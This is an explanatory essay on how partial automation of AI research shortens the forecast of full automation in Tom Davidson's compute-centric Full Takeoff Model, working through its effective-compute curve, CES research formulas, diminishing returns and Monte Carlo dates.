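# How partial automation of AI research affects the chance of full automation by 2036 in Davidson's compute-centric model

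## What does Davidson's model simulate?

The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of how AI, AI research and the world economy might develop together until AI can do all the cognitive work that people do now. Tom Davidson built it while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the research institute Epoch AI wrote the code. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) uses it mainly to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of this work to being able to do all of it. The model also gives a date for when AI reaches that point. The date depends partly on a feedback loop in which AI that can do some of the work of AI research speeds up the research that leads to AI that can do all of it.

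### Effective compute

Davidson tracks progress in AI with a single quantity. Training a modern AI system means running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication). A bare count of operations is misleading, though, because better algorithms get the same ability out of fewer of them. Effective compute corrects for this. It is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, with the algorithms of 2020 set at one. For the largest training run in the world at any moment:

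effective compute = algorithm quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the run

As an invented example, suppose a company spends $100 million on a run, each dollar buys 1e17 FLOP (a 1 followed by 17 zeros), and its algorithms need a quarter of the computation that 2020 algorithms would have needed. The run uses 1e25 physical FLOP, and its effective compute is 4e25 FLOP. If spending then triples and chips and algorithms each become twice as good, effective compute rises twelvefold (3 × 2 × 2), to 4.8e26 FLOP.

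Effective compute is the product of the three factors, so their growth rates add, and faster growth in any one factor makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson gives an example in the full *Takeoff speeds report* in which spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year, compounded continuously, and increases a millionfold in about 13 years.

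Putting everything on one scale is a strong assumption, because it treats every new idea in AI as equivalent to owning more chips. Davidson acknowledges that his framework assumes full automation will come from improving and scaling present methods, without a new paradigm, and that it leaves out data and training environments as separate inputs.

### Bio Anchors, and what Davidson changed

The scale comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra known as Bio Anchors. Cotra asked how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI (AI that raises the rate of economic growth about tenfold) with 2020 algorithms and a concerted effort by researchers over several years. Nobody knows the number, so she drew on analogies with biological systems and on trends in machine learning, and her estimate spans many orders of magnitude.

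She then projected the three factors forward. In her best guess, spending on the largest run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows at 3% a year. Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency every two to three years, each up to a ceiling. Transformative AI arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement. AI progress doesn't speed up any of these trends in her model, so an AI that could do half of all chip design would not make chips improve faster.

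Davidson kept the idea of a requirement but replaced the fixed growth rates. He names two major changes in a post for a wider audience, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

In Davidson's model, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much research people do. The model uses a standard economic growth model in which each doubling of all the research done so far produces a certain number of doublings in quality. Davidson estimates about five doublings for computation per dollar and 1.25 for algorithms. Investment roughly follows its recent trend until "wake-up", which he places at the point where AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks and investors recognise its value. From then on, human labour and equipment in hardware research grow at about 17% a year, up from 4%, and labour in software research grows at 25%, up from 20%. The share of the world's AI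 chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson bases these growth rates on evidence such as munitions output in the Second World War and the revenues of the chip manufacturer TSMC, and calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The second change brings in the feedback. Bio Anchors has one threshold, and below it AI contributes nothing. Davidson lets AI do useful work before it can do everything, and for that he needs a curve that runs from effective compute to the share of tasks AI can perform. He fixes two points on it:

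- The training requirement is the effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. His best guess is 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is Cotra's median of 1e35 with a factor of ten on top, since doing every task is harder than transforming the economy.
- AI that can perform 20% of tasks needs 1e32 FLOP on his best guess.

The ratio between the two, 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap. The simulation fills in the rest of the curve from these points.

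The evidence for the size of the gap is thin and conflicting. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, took roughly 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more such steps might take AI from a fifth of tasks to all of them, which would make the gap a factor of about 100,000. Extrapolating correlations between brain size and IQ in humans far beyond the data suggests something more like 100. He considers anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The choice matters a good deal because, if the training requirement stays the same, a wider gap makes AI useful in research earlier. It then has longer to speed up research, so full automation comes sooner.

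### "Could readily automate"

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For example, a plumber does a cognitive task when working out where a leak is, but not when fitting the pipe. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020, so "20% of tasks" means tasks that accounted for a fifth of those earnings.

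AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflow, and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. AI can readily *automate* the task if there are also enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does that work. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy and ends at full automation, the first year in which AI could readily automate all of them.

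All of these milestones describe what AI could do, whether or not it is deployed. In the year of full automation, most people might still go to work as usual because their employers have not reorganised, the law forbids automating their jobs, or customers dislike the idea. Davidson guesses that the share of tasks AI can do would take about three years to go from 20% to 100%, while actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95%, assuming the AI does what people intend.

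The simulation has no lag between the moment AI can readily automate a research task and the moment it does so. The date of full automation therefore describes a capability, but the path to that date assumes that AI laboratories and chip companies deploy AI promptly, since AI has to be used to speed up research. Davidson lists this assumption among the limitations, but he does not expect large delays because such work has no customers to win over and faces less regulation. That argument is reasonable for software research but seems weaker for chip production, where even a finished design has to wait for a factory.

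### One time step

The simulation advances in time steps, each following the same order. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the model's website, sets out three production functions, which are formulas for calculating output from inputs. One covers ordinary goods and services, another hardware research, and the third software research. The inputs to each are labour, capital, effective compute and a level of automation.

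At each step, the simulation multiplies algorithm quality, computation per dollar and spending to get the size of the largest training run. If the result is 1e32 effective FLOP, the curve implies that AI can perform 20% of tasks in the general economy. The simulation then checks whether there is enough computation to run the copies of the AI, which there usually is. Research has a separate curve with slightly lower requirements, so AI may already be able to perform something like 40% of tasks in software and hardware research.

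Next, the simulation divides people, equipment and computation among the three activities. AI does the tasks it can do, people concentrate on the rest, and research output rises. The gain from AI multiplies the gain from extra human investment. In Davidson's example, if investment doubles the input to hardware research and AI doubles it again, the total quadruples. AI also raises economic output. If it lifts GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest run, which is a share of GDP, also grows four percentage points faster.

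More software research produces better algorithms, and more hardware research produces more computation per dollar. Together with the larger budget, these advances make the next training run possible, which automates a few more tasks, and the cycle repeats. The size of the labour force and general productivity follow paths that AI does not alter.

Software research takes effect sooner than hardware research, because a better algorithm runs on every existing chip straight away, while a better chip design helps only as factories make new chips. The simulation therefore tracks the world's stock of chips separately from each year's production.

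### Two loops, often in one number

That cycle contains two feedbacks. In the research feedback, AI does part of the research that improves algorithms and chips, so the same money buys more effective compute. The extra compute allows bigger training runs, which extend AI to new tasks, and lets more copies of AI run on the tasks it has already taken over. In the spending feedback, AI raises economic output, which increases the money available for chips and training runs. This would happen even if AI did no research.

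Wake-up is people spending more of their own money and effort in response to AI's abilities. It is separate from the use of AI in the laboratory and in the wider economy, and a simulation could include it without either.

The two feedbacks have to be judged on different evidence. Someone might be confident that AI speeds up programming at AI companies but doubt that it will do much for world GDP growth in the next ten years. The feedbacks also become important at different stages of automation. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that once AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, it adds more to growth in research input than rising human investment does. Its effect on spending becomes significant at about 45%. Both estimates come from a simplified version of the model that leaves out bottlenecks from the tasks AI cannot do, and including those bottlenecks would raise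 both percentages somewhat.

The published results tend to combine the two feedbacks. When Davidson explains why his model gives earlier dates than Bio Anchors, he offers a single figure for the "speed-up from pre-AGI systems", which covers faster software research, faster hardware research and higher GDP. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. His estimate of how much automation shortens takeoff also covers all three effects. Since both feedbacks push in the same direction, these figures are best read as upper bounds on what the research feedback contributes by itself.

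### The playground and the Monte Carlo analysis

Anyone can run the model in the "playground" on the website that Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced. The user enters parameter values and gets graphs of the main variables over time, along with summary tables. The adjustable parameters include the training requirement, the effective FLOP gap, how fast human investment rises, how quickly the returns to research diminish, and how much the tasks that AI cannot perform hold up everything else. Each set of inputs produces one simulated history, with a single date for each milestone and no probabilities.

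The inputs have conservative, best-guess and aggressive values. "Aggressive" means a faster takeoff, but not necessarily an earlier one. A narrow effective FLOP gap, for example, counts as aggressive because AI crosses it quickly. But if the training requirement is fixed, a narrower gap delays full automation because AI has less time to help.

Davidson and Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo analysis to get probabilities. Davidson does not know the right value for any of the important inputs, so the computer draws a value for each at random from the range he thinks plausible, runs the simulation, and records the date of full automation. It repeats this 10,000 times with new draws. If 4,000 of those runs reached full automation by a given year, the model's probability of full automation by that year would be 40%.

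The draws are correlated. A run with fast growth in software investment tends to have fast growth in hardware investment too, and a high training requirement makes a wide gap more likely. Some combinations of inputs imply that the AI of the time could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy, or more than 5% of AI research. Davidson took that to be false, so the procedure keeps the training requirement from such a run and redraws the other inputs until they no longer imply it. It is less clear how the procedure treats extreme values. Davidson describes drawing every value from between the conservative and aggressive settings, but in the instructions for the public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, those settings are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a wider distribution.

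A probability of this kind expresses Davidson's uncertainty about the inputs, passed through one fixed set of equations. If the equations are wrong, for instance because laboratories take two years to put new AI to work, running them another 10,000 times will not reveal the error. Davidson uses his own judgment to adjust the output for what the model omits before stating his beliefs.

We can now ask how much of the model's probability of full automation by 2036 comes from the research feedback, and what dates the model would predict for full automation if that feedback were removed.

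## How does automating part of research speed up the rest?

The strength of the research feedback depends on how many research tasks a bigger training run lets AI do, how much this adds to a year's research, and how much the extra research improves algorithms and chips. Automation can multiply a year's research several times over, but diminishing returns later offset much of that gain.

### From training runs to tasks

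Davidson fixes the curve that links effective compute to tasks at only two points, 20% and 100%. The code that Epoch AI wrote fills in the rest with a simple rule. It takes the seventh root of the effective FLOP gap, which we can write as u, and divides the full training requirement by powers of u. The divisor is u^4 for 50% of tasks, u^7 for 20% (u^7 is the gap itself), u^8.5 for 10% and u^9.5 for 5%. With Davidson's best guesses, a full requirement of 1e36 FLOP and a gap of 10,000, u is about 3.7, and the rule gives these requirements:

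| Share of tasks AI can perform | Effective FLOP needed | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1e30.6 | |
| 10% | 1e31.1 | 3.7 times |
| 20% | 1e32 | 7.2 times |
| 50% | 1e33.7 | 52 times |
| 100% | 1e36 | 193 times |

The increases get larger down the table, but each one also covers more tasks. A tenfold increase in effective compute works out to about 9 percentage points of tasks near the bottom of the curve, 17 or 18 points between 20% and 50%, and 22 points between 50% and 100%. The share of tasks AI can do would therefore rise at an increasing rate even if AI gave researchers no help and effective compute grew at a steady rate. Some of the acceleration in the model comes from the shape of this curve rather than from research feedback.

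Davidson calls the method "pretty hacky" in the *Takeoff speeds report*, and no evidence about particular tasks supports those powers of u. The rule also links the requirements for easy tasks to those for hard ones. If the gap widens tenfold while the full requirement stays the same, the requirement for 20% of tasks falls tenfold, and the requirement for 5% falls about 23-fold. This is questionable, because learning that the hardest tasks are further off is no reason to think the easiest ones are closer.

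The table describes the general economy, and the requirements for research tasks are slightly lower. The size of the largest training run nearly always determines when AI takes over a task, because a shortage of computation for running the AI rarely holds automation back. In Davidson's central estimate, the training requirement rises 10,000-fold between the 20% point and the 100% point, while the computation needed to run the AI rises only a hundredfold. One reason is that an AI that takes ten times as much computation to run typically takes a hundred times as much to train. There are also very few AI researchers relative to the supply of chips. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the best-guess inputs imply enough computation to run about 10 trillion copies of the first AI that can do everything, and Davidson puts the number of people working on software for leading AI systems in the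 tens of thousands.

### From tasks to research output

Davidson uses a standard formula from the economics of automation to convert the share of automated tasks into an amount of research. The formula treats research as a large number of equally important tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and checking a result. Output depends on how much work goes into each task.

Suppose AI takes over half of the research tasks. The researchers who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. AI does at least as much on its own tasks, because the simulation counts a task as automated only when AI can replace everyone who does it. Research output therefore at least doubles. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x).

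AI can do much more than match the researchers, though. Companies can run a thousand copies on a task that used to occupy one person. The extra work raises output further, but by less and less, because the tasks that people still do hold up the rest. The limit, with unlimited AI, is

maximum boost = 1/(1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The Greek letter ρ (rho) describes how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes, and a surplus of code makes up fully for a lack of ideas. At ρ = 0 a surplus still helps without limit, though with falling returns. The formula for the maximum applies when ρ is negative. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest task determines the output of the whole. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so the maximum boost is the cube of the minimum:

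| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum boost | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Both limits come from one equation. *Constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES, is the economists' name for this type of production function, and all three production functions in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* are of this type. In a stripped-down form,

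research output = [x × a^ρ + (1−x) × h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the amount of work on each task that AI does and h is the amount on each task that people do. Both start at one. After automation, h rises to 1/(1−x), because the same number of people share fewer tasks. If a only keeps pace with h, the whole expression comes to 1/(1−x). If a grows without limit and ρ is negative, a^ρ shrinks to nothing, and what is left works out to the maximum.

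In the same equation, extra copies of AI quickly run into the bottleneck. With half the tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, AI that does ten times as much work per task as the people do raises research output 4.6 times. A hundred times as much work raises output 6.6 times, and a thousand times as much raises it 7.5 times. The first factor of ten brings about 44% of the possible gain above the minimum, and the second raises this to about 77%. Once there are many copies, the share of tasks automated therefore matters more in this model than the number of copies.

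More effective compute allows larger training runs, which raise x, and more copies, which move the boost from the minimum towards the maximum. The number of copies can grow quickly in the model because, after wake-up, the share of the world's computation that goes to AI doing software research rises rapidly to a cap. Davidson gives this cap as about 10% in one place and about 20% in another.

The maximum boost depends heavily on ρ. With half the tasks automated, it is 32 times at ρ = −0.25, 8 times at −0.5, 4 times at −1 and 2.8 times at −2. Davidson had only what he calls "weakly-relevant empirical evidence" for choosing among such values. The minimum boost doesn't depend on ρ, so it is the safer figure if the other assumptions hold.

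Davidson's threshold of 25%, above which AI adds more to growth in research input than people do, comes from the simpler case of ρ = 0. There, growth from AI equals the automated share of tasks multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at about 100% a year, AI that does a quarter of the tasks adds 25% a year, which equals the growth Davidson expects from human investment in software. In a footnote, he guesses that about 35% is a more realistic threshold, given bottlenecks and other complications.

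### People, equipment and experiments

The minimum boost of 1/(1−x) assumes that researchers move immediately to tasks AI cannot yet do. Davidson finds this reasonable for a coding assistant that speeds up one part of a job, but wrong for an AI that takes over a whole job, since the people who did it would need time to find and learn other work. He expects the error to be small in AI research because he does not expect AI to take over any single research job completely before research is fully automated. A programmer who no longer writes routine code can immediately spend that time planning experiments. The formula also makes the less certain assumption that this programmer will be as good at planning experiments as at writing code.

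Some research tasks, such as testing materials and new chip designs, are done with equipment rather than by people or AI. In the simulation, equipment does a fixed 30% of hardware research work, and more thinking cannot replace it. Davidson's "wild guess" is that hardware research would go about 100 times faster if AI automated every cognitive task and companies ran unlimited copies, but nobody added equipment. In the same scenario, world output would rise only about sixfold, because equipment matters more in the rest of the economy.

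The boosts in the table leave out the limits set by equipment, so they are too high for hardware research. Suppose equipment stays fixed, does 30% of the work, and limits research strongly enough to produce Davidson's hundredfold maximum. By a rough calculation, the boost from automating half of the cognitive tasks then falls from between 2 and 8 times to between about 1.6 and 3.8 times. In the simulation the stock of equipment grows, which raises these figures, but it grows more slowly than companies can start new copies of an AI.

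In software research, the compute used for experiments serves as equipment. Researchers who think of a better training method have to train models to find out whether it works. The simulation measures this compute in physical FLOP rather than effective compute. A more efficient algorithm therefore increases the number of AI researchers but not the supply of compute for experiments, which grows only with more or better chips.

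### Diminishing returns

The boost from automation applies to the amount of research done in a year, not directly to progress. Each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Davidson represents this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The value of r is 1.25 for software and about 5 for hardware.

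Davidson gets these numbers by dividing one historical growth rate by another. The computation per dollar of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI, grew at 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, while cumulative hardware research grew at 5.4%, giving a ratio of 5.2. For software, he uses OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. This means efficiency grew at 52% a year, against roughly 20% for spending on computer vision research, a ratio of about 2.5. Davidson then halves this ratio because, following Cotra, he expects slower progress towards AI that nobody has yet built than on a benchmark that gives researchers quick feedback.

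The halving is a judgment, and the data on research spending are poor because they come from counting paper authors. Davidson varies software returns from 0.8 to 5 in the Monte Carlo analysis.

With returns of 1.25, researchers have to add 74% to all the software research ever done to double the efficiency of algorithms. Each doubling therefore takes 74% more work than the previous one. Hardware research has returns of 5, so doubling computation per dollar requires adding only about 15% to all past hardware research. The returns also fall as a technology improves. For example, if hardware had returns of 2 and could improve a millionfold before reaching its physical limit, the simulation would lower the returns to 1 by the time hardware had improved a thousandfold.

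Researchers also become less productive as more of them work at the same time, which economists call "stepping on toes". Ten researchers working for ten years usually get further than a hundred working for one year, because the hundred duplicate each other's work and can't build on results that don't exist yet. The model raises the number of researchers to a power λ (lambda), for which Davidson's rough best guess is two-thirds. Doubling the number of researchers therefore multiplies effective research by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

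AI partly escapes this penalty. A single AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can do as much work as a thousand people, but in sequence, so each step builds on the last. With λ at two-thirds, its advantage over a thousand people working side by side is a factor of ten. Davidson multiplies this by three because AI does not need sleep or leisure, and by two for better motivation. These factors are also guesses, and together they give the 60-fold productivity advantage in research that Davidson assumes for an AI able to do everything.

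### What happens when research input doubles

An example calculated from Davidson's estimates shows how the boost and the diminishing returns combine. It is not output from the simulation, and it leaves out the penalty for parallel work.

Suppose cumulative software research has been growing at 25% a year. With returns of 1.25, algorithms improve at about 31% a year (1.25 × 25%). Now AI takes over half the research tasks and produces only the minimum boost, so annual research input suddenly doubles. From then on it grows at the same 25% a year as before, from the higher level. At the moment of the change, cumulative research grows twice as fast as it did, and so do algorithms. But the total is now building up more quickly, so each year's research is a smaller addition to it, and growth falls back:

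| Years after the doubling | Software growth per year | Lead over the old path, in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 0 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 45% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 36% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 33% | 2.6 |
| Eventually | 31% | 2.8 |

Software growth returns to its old rate even though yearly research stays at twice what it would have been. But cumulative research also ends up twice as large as it would have been, which gives algorithms a lasting lead of 1.25 doublings, a factor of about 2.4. That much progress would have taken 2.8 years at the old pace.

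With the parallel penalty included, growth would jump to about 50% instead of 62%, and the lead would build up more slowly. The lead would still eventually reach 2.8 years, as long as the returns to research are fitted to the same historical data. Those data show only the combined effect of the returns and the penalty, so a stronger penalty implies higher underlying returns, and the two cancel out in the long run.

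The speedup from doubling annual research fades more slowly in hardware. Cumulative hardware research has been growing at only about 5% a year, so the extra research takes longer to increase the total. Five years after a doubling, hardware would still be improving about 1.6 times as fast as before.

Because the boost fades, Davidson warns in the Open Philanthropy summary that his boost figures describe the short-term effect of AI taking over the tasks all at once. If the effective FLOP gap is narrow, AI moves from some of the tasks to all of them before diminishing returns have had much effect, and the figures are roughly right. If the gap is wide, they overstate the speed of research, perhaps by a lot. The simulation accounts for this by adding up research step by step.

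### Davidson's toy model

In the simulation, the boost keeps growing because AI keeps taking over more tasks. Davidson uses a very simple model to show how this affects the time needed to reach full automation. In this model, the distance left to full automation starts at 1 and ends at 0. Without help from AI, progress covers this distance at a constant speed of one unit per second. With help, the speed is 1/d when a distance d remains, so it is 1 at the start, 2 halfway, and 10 with a tenth of the distance left. This matches the minimum boost if d is the share of tasks that people still do.

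Crossing the last part of the road, of length f, takes f seconds without help. With help, speed rises along the way and the crossing takes f²/2 seconds, so it is 2/f times as fast. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of tasks, which leaves f = 0.8 and makes the crossing 2.5 times as fast. In the simulation, automation also shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, and Davidson calls the results "strikingly similar".

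The agreement between the toy model and the simulation is weaker support than it appears, because the toy model's errors may happen to cancel. The toy model overstates AI's help by leaving out diminishing returns, and understates it by leaving out the extra output from running many copies of an AI and the effect of AI on spending. The simulation includes all of these.

In the toy model, AI's help saves the most time late in automation. If takeoff, the period from 20% to 100% of tasks automated, would last eight years without that help, it lasts 3.2 years with it. Going from 20% to 60% takes 2.4 years instead of four, and going from 60% to 100% takes 0.8 years instead of four, so two-thirds of the saving comes in the second half. Before takeoff, AI's help shortens the time from 0% to 20% by only a tenth.

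The Monte Carlo results follow the same pattern. The median time for software efficiency to double falls from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and about ten weeks in the final year. Part of this acceleration comes from rising human investment rather than AI. Still, if the model is right, AI that does a fifth or a third of research should speed it up only modestly, and that would be a poor guide to the speed-up near full automation.

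### A speed-up is not a runaway

If AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, Davidson calculates that progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of the total amount of software research ever done more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to complete one such doubling. The next takes twice as much work. If efficiency has more than doubled, the same chips can run more than 2,000 AI researchers, who finish in less than a year, and the doubling after that is faster still. If efficiency has less than doubled, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress slows unless companies add chips.

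The dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress is therefore r = 1, where a doubling of research exactly doubles efficiency. (With the parallel penalty, r × λ has to exceed 1.) Davidson's value of 1.25 is slightly above the line. If the number of AI researchers changed only at the end of each doubling of efficiency, each doubling would take about 16% less time than the one before. With returns of 0.8, the bottom of his range, each would take about 15% longer. Returns will also probably have fallen by the time AI can do all the research. Davidson puts the chance of a temporary runaway in software alone at about 65%. Returns to hardware research are well above 1, at about 3.5 after allowing for equipment, but progress is slowed by having to manufacture each new generation of chips.

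Runaway progress is much harder to get while AI does only part of the work. In the simple version with ρ = 0, adding AI researchers helps only with the tasks AI does, so the software returns of 1.25 are multiplied by AI's share of tasks. A runaway requires the result to exceed 1, which happens only when AI does more than 80% of software research. With ρ at −0.5, no share short of 100% is enough. AI that does half the tasks can then raise research output at most eightfold, however many copies run. Once output is close to that limit, progress slows unless people put in more effort or AI takes over more tasks.

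Partial automation can still bring full automation forward by speeding up the growth of effective compute, which only has to reach a fixed requirement in the model. Larger budgets and more researchers are already raising it towards that level. In the worked example, the doubled research input makes algorithms 2.4 times more efficient than they would otherwise have been. This gain equals 2.8 years of software progress but saves much less calendar time, because spending and chips also raise effective compute. Davidson estimates that human investment alone would raise the effective compute of the largest training run about tenfold every two years during takeoff. At that rate, a factor of 2.4 saves about nine months.

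Those nine months are only the first round of savings. Because effective compute grows sooner, AI takes over the next tasks sooner, which speeds up research again and saves more time. Suppose, for illustration, that each round saves half as much time as the one before. The second round saves four and a half months, the third a little over two, and the total approaches 18 months. The feedback then doubles the original saving, even though it would die out if people stopped increasing their own investment.

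## How many years does the feedback take off the central forecast?

With every input at his best guess, Davidson gets full automation in 2044. Without AI's help in research and in the wider economy, the same inputs would give roughly 2050 or 2051. He doesn't publish this later date, but it follows by addition from two results he does publish, on the length of takeoff and on how far his dates differ from those of Bio Anchors.

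### Takeoff with and without automation

In the best-guess run, AI takes about five years to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. When Davidson's simulation leaves out the effects of automation but still lets human investment rise, this takes about 12 years. He suggests picturing this second case as a world where AI companies build better and better systems but only use them for demonstrations. The demonstrations impress investors, so wake-up still happens and budgets still grow, but no AI writes code for a laboratory, helps to design a chip or adds anything to GDP. The difference of about seven years is the combined effect of research feedback and spending feedback during takeoff.

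The table in Davidson's summary could wrongly suggest that automation saves only three years, because it lists eight years for takeoff without automation and five for the full simulation but leaves out the 12-year figure. It also lists three years for the median of the Monte Carlo analysis.

The eight years come from a hand calculation in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's version of the summary. AI has to cross a 10,000-fold gap in effective FLOP. Within two or three years of wake-up, companies can get a factor of ten by putting a larger share of the world's AI chips into one training run. Bigger chip budgets, better chips and better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. Together they multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, so this takes about seven and a half years, which the footnote rounds to eight.

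The simulation takes four years longer because it includes complications that the hand calculation ignores, several of which the *Takeoff speeds report* describes. A training run can use chips from earlier years, so its size depends on the world's whole stock of chips, which takes time to respond when factories step up production. The penalty for parallel work causes a similar delay in research. The stronger the penalty, the longer it takes for faster growth in chip research spending to make chips improve faster. Returns to research also fall as chips and algorithms approach their physical limits.

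With the factor of 10,000 spread evenly over each period, effective compute multiplies by about 3.2 each year in the hand calculation, 2.2 in the simulation without automation, and 6.3 in the simulation with automation.

Automation shortens the forecast by about seven years, from 12 to five. The 12 years is the right starting point because it comes from the same simulation as the five. The ratio between them is 2.4, close to the factor of 2.5 that Davidson gives for the effect of automation. Because the 12 and the five are both rounded, the true reduction could easily be six or eight years.

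Twelve years is also about what Bio Anchors would imply. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in 11 years if spending was still rising quickly, or in 15 years if spending growth had already slowed to 3%. Davidson assumes that investment surges after wake-up, but with the delays included in the simulation, the surge gets AI across the gap hardly any faster than Cotra's steady trends would. Takeoff is short in the best-guess run mainly because of automation.

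### The difference from Bio Anchors

The length of takeoff doesn't say when takeoff starts. For the date of full automation, Davidson compares his model with Bio Anchors at three levels of difficulty:

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors: transformative AI | Full Takeoff Model: full automation | Difference between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 1,000 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
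| 1e36 | 10,000 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 1e39 | 1,000,000 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

Davidson's table gives the last difference as eight years, but the dates it lists, 2050 and 2062, are twelve years apart. The 2062 date fits Cotra's growth rates, so the mistake is probably in the 2050 date or the eight-year difference.

The difference grows down the table partly because the gap between the training requirements for 20% of tasks and for all tasks widens as the requirements rise. From the top row to the bottom, the requirement for all tasks rises a millionfold, but the requirement for 20% of tasks rises only a thousandfold, from 1e30 to 1e33 FLOP. In the harder cases, more of the progress toward full automation therefore has to happen after AI becomes useful.

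The two columns of dates also describe different milestones, and Davidson's requires ten times as much effective compute. In the middle row, the Bio Anchors date of 2050 is for reaching 1e35 FLOP, while the Full Takeoff Model's date of 2044 is for reaching 1e36 FLOP.

At Cotra's growth rates, another factor of ten takes three to four years, so Bio Anchors would reach 1e36 FLOP in about 2053 or 2054. The two models then differ by nine or ten years on the same milestone. This difference is calculated here and is not a published result, but it agrees with the ten-year gap in Davidson's summary between the median AGI dates in Bio Anchors (2053) and the Monte Carlo analysis (2043).

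Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to the speed-up from earlier AI systems, which includes both research feedback and spending feedback. He attributes about two more to faster growth in the share of world output spent on a single training run. He expects spending on the largest run to keep doubling about every three years until it reaches about 1% of world GDP, whereas in Bio Anchors its growth slows at about $200 billion. Those two years aren't feedback, because investors would spend the extra money even if AI did no research and added nothing to GDP.

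The six-year and two-year effects should together make Davidson's dates eight years earlier than those in Bio Anchors, but the dates in the middle row are only six years apart. That leaves two years for everything that delays his forecast relative to Bio Anchors, yet the higher bar of full automation should add three or four years by itself. He presents the two effects as the most important reasons for the earlier dates, so smaller ones may make up the difference. Even so, the six-year figure is probably reliable only to within a year or two.

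### The central date without feedback

Two simple calculations from published figures give a best-guess date without the feedback. Neither result is output from the simulation.

- Adding back the six years that Davidson attributes to earlier AI systems moves full automation from 2044 to 2050.
- Adding back the seven years that automation takes off takeoff moves it to 2051.

The 2051 date assumes that takeoff would start at the same time without AI's help. In the best-guess run, takeoff starts in about 2039, and AI is already doing some research by then. The resulting error is probably less than a year. Effective compute has to grow about 27-fold for AI to go from 5% of tasks to 20%. Human investment alone would take two to four years to achieve that at the rates in the hand calculation. Even if AI shortened that period by a fifth, it would save less than a year.

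The 2050 date should include this early help, because the six-year figure covers the whole period up to full automation. If the figures were exact, the six-year figure would therefore be larger than the seven-year one. It is smaller, which is another sign of how rough the figures are.

A check that uses neither figure gives a similar date. Bio Anchors would reach 1e36 FLOP in about 2053 or 2054. Subtracting two years for Davidson's faster spending gives 2051 or 2052, and the delays he added would push this somewhat later. So 2050 or 2051 seems about right for the central date without feedback, though it is more likely to be too early than too late.

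In all these versions, takeoff hasn't started by 2036. The central forecast shows how many years the feedback saves, but any effect on the probability of full automation by 2036 has to come from runs that reach it sooner, usually because their training requirements are lower.

### How much of this is research?

Both dates are calculated without the spending feedback or the research feedback, so the research feedback alone accounts for only part of the six or seven years.

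Some other figures from the Monte Carlo analysis allow a rough guess at the split. Davidson reports the median time that world output, software and computation per dollar each take to double at various points before full automation. Converted into continuously compounded growth rates, these are:

| Years before full automation | World output | Software | Computation per dollar | Output's share of the added growth |
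|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 24% | 22% | |
| 5 | 8% | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| 2 | 29% | 58% | 58% | 27% |
| 1 | 99% | 347% | 231% | 15% |

The last column shows how many percentage points each growth rate has gained since ten years before full automation. Two years before full automation, for example, world output is growing 26 points faster, software 34 points faster and computation per dollar 35 points faster. Spending on the largest run speeds up in step with output, so it accounts for about 26 of the 95 added points.

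If a quarter to a third of the six years came from spending, the research feedback would account for four to four and a half years. Removing it alone would then move full automation to about 2048. This estimate is much weaker than 2050 or 2051, because the three medians can come from different runs and rising human investment causes part of the acceleration in software and chips. Davidson also thinks the growth rates for output are too high, because the simulation ignores delays in deployment. The two feedbacks strengthen each other, since bigger budgets pay for training runs that automate more research. Removing the research feedback would weaken the spending feedback too, so 2048 may be too early.

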